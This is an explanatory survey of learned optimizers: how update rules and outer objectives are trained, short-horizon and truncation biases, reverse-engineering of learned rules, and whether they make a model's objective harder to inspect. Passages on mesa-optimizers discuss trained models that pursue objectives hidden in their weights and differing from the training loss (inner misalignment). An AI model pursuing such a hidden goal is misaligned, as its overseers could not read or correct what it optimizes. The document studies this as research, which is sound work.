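# Learned optimizers and whether they make a model's objective harder to inspect

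## Objectives, update rules and which of them can be learned

A learned optimizer is a trained program, usually a neural network, that changes something step by step to improve a score. It replaces a hand-written rule such as gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known early example, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next.

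An objective is the score that training tries to improve, called a loss when lower is better. In ordinary machine learning, a person writes both the objective and the update rule used to improve it, and anyone with the code can read them. With a learned optimizer, training produces the update rule, and sometimes the objective too, as numerical weights instead of a formula. People who want to know what an AI system pursues before they rely on it therefore have reason to ask whether learned optimizers make the objective harder to inspect.

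Learned optimizers are still uncommon in practice. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that large training runs often rely on Adam, a hand-written rule from 2015. But training a learned optimizer now takes far less computing than it used to. VeLO, an earlier one, took 4,000 months of computing on TPUs (Google's AI chips) and did not carry over to tasks above 600 million parameters. Celo2 is a small network that learned its rule in 4.5 GPU-hours, on four tiny image-classification tasks. It then trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters at least as well as a tuned version of Adam.

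### An objective and a step downhill

An objective is a function that gives each candidate a single number. Take a candidate that is itself just one number, θ, and the objective

f(θ) = (θ − 3)².

The objective is 9 at θ = 0 and reaches its lowest value, 0, at θ = 3. Its gradient, or slope, is 2(θ − 3), which measures how fast the objective rises as θ rises. At θ = 0 the gradient is −6, so a small increase in θ lowers the objective by about six times that amount.

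Gradient descent moves the candidate against the slope:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇f(θₜ),

where ∇f is the gradient and α, the step size or learning rate, sets how far to move. With α = 0.1 the first step goes from 0 to 0.6, and the objective drops from 9 to 5.76. The slope at 0.6 is −4.8, so the next step reaches 1.08 and an objective of about 3.69. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after twenty steps θ stands at about 2.97. When engineers train a neural network, θ stands for millions or billions of weights, the gradient is a list of as many slopes, and the objective is typically the average error on a set of examples. The step has the same form.

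An update rule is any rule that turns the current candidate, together with information such as a gradient, into the next candidate. In the example, the objective and the update rule can be changed separately. If we replace the 3 in the objective with a 5, the same rule moves the candidate toward 5. Changing α instead doesn't affect which θ is best. With the original objective and α = 0.5, the candidate reaches 3 in a single step, while with α = 1.1 it overshoots by more each time and never settles.

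The step size α affects the result if the optimizer stops early. Two steps with α = 0.1 end at 1.08, while two steps with α = 0.5 end at 3. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025) generalize this point in *Deep Unfolding*, a tutorial on turning optimization algorithms into trainable networks. A solver's settings often make no difference to the answer once it has converged, but they shape the answer when the solver runs for a small, fixed number of steps. Many learned optimizers run this way, so how they optimize partly determines what they produce.

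In the example, the objective is explicit, meaning it is a separate function a person can evaluate, read and replace.

### Which part training supplies

Either part can come from a person or from training. In ordinary training, people write both. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the loss and replaced the rule:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ(∇f(θₜ), φ).

The network g, with weights φ, takes the gradient as input and outputs the step. The user still supplies the function f. The model or variable that the optimizer changes is called the optimizee. Training φ requires another score, the outer objective (or meta-objective), which measures how well the optimizer works. Here it was the optimizee's loss, summed over a whole run.

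The reverse arrangement fixes the update rule and learns the objective. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to output a single number, an energy, for a context paired with a candidate answer, with low energy for pairs that fit. To answer, the model starts from a random candidate and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the energy. Learned objectives can also train other models. *Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) trained loss functions and then used them to train models on a range of tasks. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a neural network to define the loss for agents that learn by trial and error.

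Training can produce both the objective and the update rule and still keep them separate. *Meta-Learning Neural Procedural Biases* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called NPBML, in which a model learns a new task from a few labelled examples. A learned loss network scores the model's weights, and a learned matrix stretches and turns the gradient of that loss before each step.

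A learned update rule can also absorb part of the objective. In *Recurrent Inference Machines for Solving Inverse Problems*, Putzky and Welling (2017) studied how to recover a clean image from a damaged measurement. The classical method uses gradient ascent to maximize the sum of two terms, one for how well the candidate image explains the measurement and one, the prior, for how plausible it is as an image. Putzky and Welling observed that this method uses only the prior's gradient, never its value, so they stopped learning the prior as a function and trained one network to output the whole step. The prior and the step size are then both implicit in the network's weights. The gradient of the measurement term is still computed outside the network and given to it as an input. By replacing that gradient, they used a model trained to restore images from random projections to fill in missing pixels,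 without retraining.

| Case | Objective | Update rule | Example | What the optimizer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Hand-written | Hand-written | A language model trained with Adam | The model's weights |
| Learned rule on a given loss | Hand-written | Learned | The recurrent optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues | The model's weights |
| Fixed rule on a learned energy | Learned | Hand-written (gradient descent) | The Energy-Based Transformer of Gladstone and colleagues | A candidate answer |
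| Both learned, as separate parts | Learned loss network | Learned matrix applied to the gradient | NPBML, by Raymond and colleagues | The model's weights |
| Both fused in one network | Measurement term given, prior absorbed into the network | Learned | The Recurrent Inference Machine of Putzky and Welling | A candidate image |

Simple algebra on the earlier example is enough to see what fusion does. With f(θ) = (θ − 3)² and α = 0.1, the descent step simplifies to

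θₜ₊₁ = 0.8θₜ + 0.6.

This line produces the same path as before (0, 0.6, 1.08, ...), but neither the 3 nor the 0.1 appears in it. A reader can recover the 3 by solving θ = 0.8θ + 0.6, which gives the point where the rule stops changing θ. The 0.1 can't be recovered, because the objective 2(θ − 3)² with a step size of 0.05 gives exactly the same line. Raymond and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in their own system, where the learned loss can absorb the learning rate because a steeper loss acts like a longer step. Making a loss steeper throughout doesn't move its lowest point, so this ambiguity alone is harmless. But it does mean that the border between "what" and "how" is partly a matter of convention, even where the designers drew one.

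The same thing happens at full scale in LISTA, a 2010 method for recovering signals that consist mostly of zeros, which Shlezinger and colleagues treat as the origin of their field. The hand-written algorithm behind it uses a measurement matrix H, a penalty ρ that favors zeros, and a step size μ. LISTA replaces these with two learned matrices and a learned threshold at every step. If the matrices are μHᵀ and I − μHᵀH and the threshold is μρ, LISTA is identical to the hand-written algorithm; the second matrix is the many-dimensional counterpart of 0.8 = 1 − 0.1 × 2. But training can move the matrices and the threshold away from those values, separately at each step. The steps may then follow different objectives instead of a single shared one.

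### Optimizing a model and optimizing inside a model

The last column of the table separates two kinds of optimizer that are often confused. Some change a model's weights, while others run inside a finished model and change its answer. Shlezinger and colleagues call the first kind optimization for learning, which engineers typically carry out once, during training. They call the second kind optimization for inference, which runs again each time the system makes a decision. Celo2 is an optimizer for learning, so it is not a working part of the finished model. The Recurrent Inference Machine is an optimizer for inference, and the model produces its answer by running the optimization steps.

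A single system can involve both. Gladstone and colleagues train their network by changing its weights to lower an ordinary loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text. When the model answers, it keeps the weights fixed and changes the candidate by descent on the energy. "The model's objective" could therefore mean either the loss or the energy.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion because similar terms refer to three different things. Moudgil and colleagues use "learned optimization" for rules that train models. Shlezinger and colleagues use "learned optimizers" for solvers that produce answers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) mean a trained model that itself runs a search, whether or not anyone intended it to. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, and they expressly set aside optimizers that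 stand above training. Evan Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that "meta" is Greek for above and "mesa" was meant as its opposite, below.

Findings about one kind of learned optimizer do not necessarily hold for another. The loss that a user gives Celo2 is in the user's code, but that is not evidence about the objective of an optimizer that arose inside a model during training for some other task. Hubinger and colleagues cite Andrychowicz and colleagues as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. The result is good evidence for that capacity, but much weaker evidence that networks would learn to optimize without being trained to, because Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their network expressly to optimize and fed it the gradients.

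Some researchers doubt that a model and its optimizer are fundamentally different. *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (2016) described learning to learn as blurring the line between models and algorithms. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) go further in *Nested Learning*, arguing that optimizers and network architectures are the same concept at different levels of one system. In their view, each level has its own objective, and Adam is a kind of memory that compresses gradients, much as other parts of a network compress text.

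*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion. It uses one formula to describe both learned optimizers and in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In this formula, one function processes the data about the task and a second answers the query. Any computation in the first function could move into the second, so the paper adopts the convention that whatever does not depend on the query belongs to the first.

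These arguments show that one mathematical description can cover both kinds of optimizer, but not that both are equally easy to inspect. If every level has its own objective, it becomes more important to state which level is under discussion and whether a person or training supplied its objective.

### Three grades of inspection

An objective is easiest to inspect when it is written down as a function, because a person can evaluate it on candidates, read it and replace it with another. A hand-written loss such as (θ − 3)² allows all three. A learned energy can also be evaluated on any candidate and replaced, but few would say it can be read in the same sense, because understanding it requires interpreting a large network.

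Inspecting an objective is harder when it is not a separate function but a researcher can still locate it in the weights. School algebra is enough to find the objective in the line 0.8θ + 0.6, but not in a large network. Mittal and colleagues note that with in-context learning it is hard even to tell which internal activity carries information about the task and which serves the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if its objective is "explicitly represented within the system", and an objective located in the weights can meet that condition. "Explicit" in their sense therefore does not require a function that someone can take out and replace.

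In the hardest case, an observer can only infer the objective from behavior. Hubinger and colleagues call this inferred objective the behavioral objective and define it as what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out goals from actions, would recover. They caution that any object has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, which scores perfectly on the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Many different objectives can also fit the same behavior. Suppose that a rule settles at 3 from every starting point between 0 and 5. It could be descending (θ − 3)², the distance from 3, or a function with a second, deeper minimum at 40, far from any point tested.

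Researchers disagree about which of these grades applies to learned optimizers. Some think the objective stays visible because the optimizer's user still supplies the loss. Others think training can produce an optimizer inside a model, with an objective that nobody wrote and that is hidden in the weights. Still others doubt that there must be a separate objective to find. They differ on four questions: whether a learned update rule minimizes any function at all, whether an objective keeps its meaning when it is trained together with its optimizer, whether researchers can read an objective out of a trained network, and how much a readable objective reduces performance.

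## How a recurrent network was trained to replace gradient descent

Attempts to learn an update rule go back to the 1980s. Schmidhuber described networks that modify their own weights, but the scheme was so general that its learning rules were very hard to train. Around 1990, Bengio and colleagues trained simple formulas that adjust a network's connections without backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient by working backward from its error. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues fed the output of backpropagation in one network into a second network that did the learning, and trained the two together. The 2016 method of Andrychowicz and colleagues builds on this work by changing the second network so that it can handle much larger optimizees.

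People who design optimizers by hand usually study a class of problems and derive an update rule that suits it. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead specified the class with example problems and used training to find the rule.

### One small network for every weight

With the network's memory written out, the update rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ, where (gₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m(∇ₜ, hₜ, φ).

Here m is the recurrent network, ∇ₜ is the gradient of f at θₜ, and hₜ is the memory, which the network updates at each step. Plain gradient descent is the special case gₜ = −α∇ₜ, which needs no memory. Memory lets the step also depend on past gradients, as it does in Adam and other hand-written rules that use momentum, a running average of recent gradients.

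Andrychowicz and colleagues used a small LSTM (long short-term memory, a common recurrent design) with two layers of 20 units, and ran a separate copy of it for each coordinate, meaning each weight of the optimizee. A single network that took in the gradients of tens of thousands of weights at once would be enormous. The copies share the parameters φ but keep separate memories, so two coordinates with different gradient histories can move differently. The same LSTM works on an optimizee of any size, but each copy receives no information about the other coordinates, so the rule can't use correlations between them. An appendix describes variants in which the copies exchange information, including one that could in theory imitate BFGS, a classical method that estimates the curvature of the objective.

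This design also limits what the optimizer can store about any particular objective. Each copy's only inputs are a gradient and its memory of earlier gradients. It doesn't receive the value of f, the current value of its weight, or any indication of which weight it is changing. So φ can't contain a target value for one particular weight.

### The outer objective

The natural choice of outer objective is the expected final loss,

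L(φ) = E[f(θ_T)],

which averages the loss after the last step, T, over a collection of training problems f. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained on a weighted sum along the whole run instead:

L(φ) = E[Σₜ wₜ f(θₜ)],

with every weight wₜ equal to 1. If only the last weight is nonzero, the sum is the same as the final loss, but then only the last step provides any information for training. Equal weights provide some at every step, which makes it possible to train on part of a run. They acknowledged that this changes the objective.

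The change can affect which optimizer counts as better. Suppose one optimizer produces losses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 over three steps, and another produces 0.3 at every step. The first solves the problem, but its losses sum to 1.5 and the other's to 0.9, so the outer objective ranks the second higher. The ranking also depends on the length of the run. If both optimizers stay at their last loss, the sums are equal after five steps, and the first optimizer has the lower sum from the sixth step on.

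To improve φ, they unrolled the optimizer, which means they ran it for a number of steps, treated the run as one long computation, and backpropagated through it. The result only approximated the gradient of the sum because they took two shortcuts. One was truncation. In the first experiments, a run lasted 100 steps but backpropagation covered only 20 at a time, so the computed gradient ignored how a step affected losses after its own 20-step window.

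The other shortcut was to leave out second derivatives. The weights φ affect later losses directly, by determining each step, and indirectly, because each step moves θ and so changes the gradients that the network receives afterward. Accounting for the indirect effect requires the derivative of a gradient. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided computing it by assuming that the gradients don't depend on φ. In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) attributed the omission to limitations of the Torch software library and restored the missing terms.

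Omitting the second-derivative term can reverse the sign of the derivative used for training. This happens with the earlier objective (θ − 3)² when the step size α of gradient descent is the only thing learned, starting from θ = 0 and α = 0.6. The first step overshoots to 3.6 and the second returns to 2.88. The derivative of the loss after the second step with respect to α is 0.58, so a smaller α would lower that loss. Without the second-derivative term, the result is −1.15. For the sum of the losses after both steps, omitting the term gives 6.05 instead of 7.78, which still has the right sign.

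The researchers trained the optimizer on the sum of losses across a run, but they kept the version with the best final validation loss (loss on data held back from training). To find it, they froze the optimizer at regular intervals during training and tested it.

### The four experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared their optimizer with four hand-designed ones: plain gradient descent, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov's accelerated gradient. They tuned the learning rate of each of these four for the best final error and left any other settings at their defaults. This is a fairly weak standard by later practice, since engineers often tune several settings and lower the learning rate during a run.

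The first problems were quadratic functions of ten variables, f(θ) = ‖Wθ − y‖², each with a new random matrix W and vector y. On functions not used in training, the LSTM reached much lower losses over 100 steps than any of the hand-written rules.

The second optimizee was a small network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had one hidden layer of 20 units with a sigmoid activation, which maps any input smoothly into the range from 0 to 1. Only the starting weights and the random batches of 128 images differed between runs. The LSTM again outperformed the other optimizers by a wide margin, and it kept its lead in runs of 200 steps, although it had trained on runs of only 100.

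They then applied the same LSTM, without retraining, to altered versions of the digit network. It still beat the hand-written rules on a network with 40 hidden units and on one with two hidden layers. It failed when they replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. They concluded that the ReLU changed the training dynamics too much. The LSTM failed even though it received correct gradients of a loss that anyone could read in the code, so a readable loss does not guarantee that a learned rule will minimize it.

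The third experiment trained a network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. A single LSTM did not work well enough for both kinds of layer, so each kind had its own LSTM. The pair trained the network much faster than the hand-written rules did, especially on subsets with only five or two of the classes. On those subsets, a pair that had trained only on the other classes did almost as well.

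In the last experiment, the LSTM adjusted the pixels of an image instead of the weights of a network. The task was to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting by minimizing a weighted sum of content, style and smoothness terms. The LSTM trained on one style and 1,800 photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. It beat all the hand-written rules on new photographs in that style. It also did very well with a new style at twice the resolution, which meant adjusting 49,152 numbers instead of 12,288.

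Wichrowska and colleagues later tested the 2016 design on digit-recognition networks with ReLU activations. They confirmed that it did not transfer to these networks and that it stopped making progress during long runs.

### Where the objectives are

To find out what their trained LSTM did, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded its updates to single color values in the image task and compared them with the updates other rules would have made at the same points. The LSTM took larger steps than plain gradient descent or Adam. It also used something like momentum, though with more noise than Adam. When they plotted the update against the current gradient, Adam's update became more negative as the gradient increased, but the LSTM's sometimes changed in the opposite direction. They cautioned that such plots are hard to interpret because each update depends on the whole history of the run.

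*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* describes a simpler test. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, with validation loss as the outer objective, and then ran it on f(x, y) = ½(x − y)². Every point with x = y has a loss of zero, so f favors none of these points over the others. Adam went to the nearest one. The learned optimizer also approached the line x = y, but it drifted along the line toward (0, 0), as if the loss included a penalty on large values. A user who read only f would not have predicted this drift. It plausibly came from the outer objective, because such penalties often help a network do well on new data, which is what validation loss measures.

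| Objective | Where it is | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the optimizee, f | In the user's code | The gradient that the optimizer receives at each step |
| Outer objective, the sum of losses along a run | In the code that trained the optimizer | The weights φ, before anyone uses the optimizer |
| Final validation loss | In the code that trained the optimizer | Which saved version of φ the researchers kept |
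| Tendencies of the trained rule, such as the drift toward (0, 0) | Nowhere in written form | Where a run ends, when f leaves this open or the run is short |

The outer objective is therefore as explicit as f, but it is defined elsewhere, and someone who downloads a finished optimizer may never see it. It also only partly describes the finished rule, because outer training often uses approximate gradients and runs that are too short.

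### Short-horizon bias

Outer training takes a lot of computation, because each update to φ requires running the optimizer on a task, and training may need thousands of updates. Researchers therefore train on short runs and hope the rule will also work on long ones. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed that an outer objective covering only a few steps systematically favors step sizes that are far too small for a long run, an effect they called short-horizon bias.

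The two-variable objective ½(θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²) shows why. It is steep along θ₁ and nearly flat along θ₂, and at the starting point θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 10, each term contributes 0.5. Suppose the gradient along θ₁ also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Gradients in neural-network training are noisy because each one is computed from a small random batch of data. With a step size of 1, the noise keeps θ₁ fluctuating widely, while θ₂ shrinks by 1% per step. With a step size of 0.1, θ₁ fluctuates less, but θ₂ shrinks by only 0.1% per step.

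After ten steps, the expected loss is 0.57 with the small step size and 0.91 with the large one, so an outer objective that covers ten steps favors the small one. After 300 steps, the loss is 0.30 with the small step size throughout, but 0.09 with the large step size for the first 290 steps and the small one for the last ten.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a noisy quadratic problem with 1,000 dimensions. They compared three ways to set the step size and momentum over 250 steps. The schedule they optimized for final loss ended at a loss of 4.25, the best fixed settings at 42.19, and a greedy schedule, which minimized the loss one step ahead, at 63.86. The bias depends on both noise and uneven curvature. When they removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one. They also proved that, for plain gradient descent, the greedy schedule is optimal when every direction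 has the same curvature and noise.

They then fitted learning-rate schedules for a digit-recognition network, using outer objectives that extended 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps ahead. After 20,000 steps of training, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the schedule from the 100-step objective as with the one from the 20,000-step objective. The gap in classification errors was smaller. They had given the outer training ample computing power, so the high loss came from the outer objective rather than from a failure to minimize it.

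These experiments tuned only learning rates and momentum, without a learned network. Wu and colleagues argued that the problem extends to whole learned rules, because a rule can implicitly contain a learning-rate schedule. Adagrad, a hand-written optimizer, does this by dividing each step by a quantity that keeps growing. The argument is reasonable, and Andrychowicz and colleagues trained mostly on runs of 100 steps.

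### Truncation bias

Longer runs don't solve the problem if backpropagation still covers only a short window of steps at a time. The outer objective may include every loss in the run, but the computed gradient leaves out each step's effect on losses beyond its window. Researchers call this error truncation bias.

*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the bias caused by truncation by learning a single number, Adam's learning rate, for a small network that trained for 10,000 steps. Outer training started close to the best value, but with short windows it moved the learning rate away from that value and increased the outer loss. The truncated gradients, added together, tended to point opposite to the true gradient. Windows of 1,000 steps or more did much better. With short windows, someone who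 inspected the code would have found a sensible outer objective even though the training procedure was moving away from its minimum.

Long windows can also make gradients explode. The derivative of a late loss with respect to the step size α contains a product of factors 1 − αH, one for each step in between, where H is the curvature of the objective. For (θ − 3)² the curvature is 2. With α = 1.1 each factor is −1.2, and the product of 100 such factors is about 80 million. Even when gradients don't explode, small differences can grow quickly. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, and within 40 steps the runs had produced very different networks. An outer objective that depends on such runs changes almost discontinuously in many places, so its gradient at any one point is of little use.

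They smoothed L(φ) by replacing it with its average over small random changes to φ. They combined two methods of estimating the gradient of this average, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy at the time. This let them lengthen the windows from 50 steps to 10,000 during outer training.

They also trained one optimizer to minimize training loss and another to minimize validation loss. Both had the same design and received gradients of the same f. The first lowered the training loss quickly but did poorly on test data, while the second reached a lower test loss than the hand-written rules.

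### Later changes to outer training

Wichrowska and colleagues later changed the outer objective by averaging the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss, so that very small losses count for much more. With 0.001 added to each loss to keep the logarithm finite, the run of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 averages −2.53 and the run of three 0.3s averages −1.20, so the run that ends at zero now ranks higher. They also varied the length of the training runs and included some very long ones. Their optimizer could train two large image classifiers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, but then stopped making progress.

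Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed truncation bias while keeping the windows short. Their method, PES, doesn't need backpropagation. It runs many copies of a task, each with different small random changes to φ, and measures which changes are associated with lower losses. Each window adds new changes, but the method attributes each loss to all the changes since the run began, so late losses still count for or against early changes. On average, this gives the correct gradient of the smoothed objective. Some error remains in practice because training updates φ between windows, while the state of the run still reflects older values of φ.

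PES works with an outer objective that is a sum over steps. Vicol and colleagues note that the final loss can also be written as such a sum, because it equals the first loss plus all the later changes in loss. In the run with losses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, the final loss is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used the final loss as the outer objective and ran every training task to completion for each gradient estimate. They found that this led to lower final losses than training on the average loss. It also made VeLO's behavior harder to follow during a run, because the loss may stop falling for a while or, in extreme cases, rise. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, a 2023 re-evaluation, notes that users must tell VeLO in advance how many steps a run will have. A user who judged VeLO by its loss halfway through a run would be using a different standard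 from the final loss it was trained to minimize.

Moudgil and colleagues went back to the average loss for Celo2, and used PES on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Celo2 still worked on a run of 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as its longest training run. Its predecessor, *Celo* (2025), had learned both a step-size schedule and an update rule. For Celo2, the researchers left the step size to the user to help the update rule work on larger tasks. This also meant that outer training no longer had to learn the step size, which short horizons distort most, and that may partly explain why Celo2 works on long runs.

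Outer training still favors the early part of a run, according to Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. Because each run normally starts from random weights, the optimizer gets far more practice on early steps than on late ones. Their method, ELO, saves the state of a run at its lowest loss, and starts most new runs from a saved state. This alone made outer training unstable, so they had the optimizer begin by imitating a hand-written one, either AdamW (a variant of Adam) or a newer rule called Muon. The outer loss at each step is

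(1 − a) × imitation loss + a × task loss,

where a rises from 0 to 1 during outer training. At the start, then, the score measures only how closely the optimizer's steps match the expert's, and f has no direct part in it. When Huang and colleagues retrained Celo2 in this way, it beat well-tuned versions of both AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, while Muon stayed ahead at 1.3 billion.

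## The view that the objective stays visible because it is supplied from outside

On one view, a learned update rule does not hide the objective, because the objective is supplied from outside the rule. In the 2016 setup of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the user's code computes the loss f and its gradient, and the trained network only turns the gradient into a step. Moudgil and colleagues call the kind of network used in Celo2 a drop-in replacement for Adam, meaning that a user can swap one for the other without changing the loss function.

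Because f is separate from the rule, the user can check the rule's results without understanding the rule. Suppose an unknown rule, applied to f(θ) = (θ − 3)², moves the candidate from 0 to 0.6, then to 2 and then to 7. The losses are 9, 5.76, 1 and 16. The user can see that the last step was a mistake, go back to θ = 2 and continue with plain gradient descent. The rule's weights affect which candidates it produces but can't change any candidate's loss.

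Engineers already can't predict Adam's path through billions of weights, so they watch the loss. *Celo* notes that most earlier work on learned optimizers also relied on loss curves or final performance. On this view, replacing Adam with a learned rule hides nothing that engineers could see before.

The user can also replace f. Celo learned its rule on four tasks, each of which involved classifying 8 × 8 pixel images with a very small network. Its developers then fixed its weights and tested it on 17 other tasks, including predicting text, compressing and rebuilding images, and training another learned optimizer. Celo's final loss was typically about a sixth lower than that of the best tuned Adam run. Celo receives more information than the 2016 LSTM did, including the current loss and how much of the run has passed, but all of it comes from the user's code.

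An optimizer is retargetable if it can optimize a new objective with nothing else changed. Celo is retargetable over a fairly wide range. The 2016 LSTM was much less retargetable because it failed when the optimizee had ReLU activations. In both cases the user could read the new loss, and the loss curve showed whether the optimizer was lowering it.

### What researchers worried about hidden objectives say

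Some of the people most concerned about hidden objectives make an exception for this setup. In an online discussion of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, someone asked whether the same problems arise when programmers write the optimization procedure and only the objective is learned. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, replied that hard-coding the optimization gives programmers more access to the learned objective. For example, they could train it directly toward a goal or force it into a certain form. If the optimization is also learned, it is hard to tell which weights of a large network represent the objective.

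Mikulik then set apart learned optimization "where you keep track of the objective which is being optimised", with the 2016 work as the example, and put it closer to hard-coded optimization. Mikulik was sorting systems by how much of the objective a programmer can see, and by that test the 2016 optimizer belongs with gradient descent, even though its optimization is learned.

The paper itself excludes such optimizers from its scope because optimizing is the task that their designers set them. Hubinger and colleagues call them "not the form of learned optimization that we are interested in". This exclusion doesn't establish that learned update rules are safe.

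The name "learning to learn" does not indicate which case applies. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss two meta-learning projects, by Wang and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues, in which a trained network handles new tasks without retraining, apparently by running its own learning procedure. They consider this research the closest existing work had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

Two other problems can remain even when the loss is visible. People may have chosen the wrong loss, which Hubinger and colleagues call a failure of outer alignment. The finished model may also pursue an objective that differs from the loss, which they call a failure of inner alignment. Both can happen with Adam too. The view concerns only what the optimizer minimizes during training, so someone can accept it and still worry about the finished model.

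### Taking a learned optimizer apart

Researchers have also made progress in explaining the learned rules themselves. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues held the optimizer's memory fixed while they varied the gradient, which let them separate the effect of the current gradient from that of earlier ones.

They trained a separate recurrent network, similar to the 2016 LSTM, as the optimizer for each of four tasks. Each network received only the gradient as input, and the outer objective was the average loss over a run. The first task was linear regression, which gives quadratic losses. The second was minimizing the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², a common test problem with a curved valley. The third was training a network of 8,577 parameters to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points,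 and the fourth was training a convolutional network of 82,250 parameters on MNIST digits.

The baselines were momentum, RMSProp and Adam, each tuned separately on each task by choosing the best of 2,500 random settings. This is a much stronger standard than the one in the 2016 experiments. The learned optimizers still had a lower average loss on all four tasks. In linear regression, momentum kept reducing the loss late in the run, but the learned optimizer had the lower average because it had been ahead earlier.

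Their first tool was the update function, a curve that gives the optimizer's step for every possible gradient while its memory stays the same. For gradient descent, the curve is a straight line through zero, and its steepness is the learning rate. Momentum adds an offset. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum setting of 0.9, the step is

Δθ = 0.9v − 0.1g,

where v is the previous step and g is the gradient. If the previous step was −0.5, the whole line shifts down by 0.45, so the weight keeps moving even when the gradient is zero. RMSProp changes the steepness of the line, and gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends. Researchers can therefore compare the curves of a learned optimizer with these known shapes.

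The second tool explains how the memory changes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points, which are memory states that stay the same from one step to the next if the gradient is held constant. Near a fixed point h*, a matrix J, called the Jacobian, approximately describes how the network updates its memory h:

hₖ₊₁ ≈ h* + J(hₖ − h*) + b gₖ,

where the vector b describes how the gradient enters the memory. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of J, the matrix only multiplies the memory by a number, the eigenvalue. If vⱼ is the part of the memory along one such direction and βⱼ is its eigenvalue, the update becomes

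vⱼ ← βⱼvⱼ + αⱼg + constant.

Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum. The eigenvalue determines how long a gradient affects the optimizer's updates. After ten steps, 35% of a gradient's contribution remains if the eigenvalue is 0.9, but only 0.1% remains if it is 0.5. A network with many memory units can act like momentum with many timescales.

For the first three tasks, the memory settled at a single fixed point, and one or two directions accounted for most of the behavior. The clearest case was a linear-regression optimizer that performed as well as momentum. Its main eigenvalue and the corresponding learning rate matched the best settings for momentum on that task. When the researchers kept only the direction associated with that eigenvalue, it behaved almost exactly like the full optimizer. With more training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum.

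This case also suggests what the weights of a learned optimizer can reveal about objectives. For quadratics whose curvature ranges from 1 to 100, classical theory gives β ≈ 0.67 and α ≈ 0.033 as the momentum settings that converge fastest in the long run. Someone who found these two numbers in a trained optimizer could work out the curvature range it was trained for, but not where the minimum of any particular quadratic is. The optimizer uses gradients to locate that minimum during the run.

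### Clipping, schedules and adaptation

The learned update functions also flattened for large gradients, which is a soft form of clipping. This mattered little in linear regression, where nearly all gradients fell in the straight part of the curve, but more on the Rosenbrock function, where a noticeable share reached the flat ends. In the MNIST optimizer, once gradients passed a certain size, larger ones led to smaller steps. The same pattern appeared in several optimizers trained from different random starts, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not say what purpose it served, if any.

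Two of the optimizers, those for linear regression and MNIST, had learned a schedule for the learning rate. Their memory drifted from its starting state toward a fixed point even when the gradient was held at zero. This drift didn't move the optimizee's weights, because it ran along directions that the output layer ignores. But it in effect kept track of time, changing the steepness of the update function so that the learning rate first rose and then fell.

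All the optimizers also took more cautious steps when gradients were large. RMSProp does this by dividing each step by a running average of gradient sizes. The first three learned optimizers used a different mechanism, which the researchers found by locating the fixed point for each of many nonzero gradients. These points formed an S-shaped curve. A series of large gradients pulls the memory toward one end of the curve, where the update function is less steep. The lowest learning rates along the curve were close to the best fixed rate for momentum, since a fixed rate has to be safe for the largest gradients momentum may encounter. A learned optimizer can move faster once gradients shrink, which probably explains part of its advantage.

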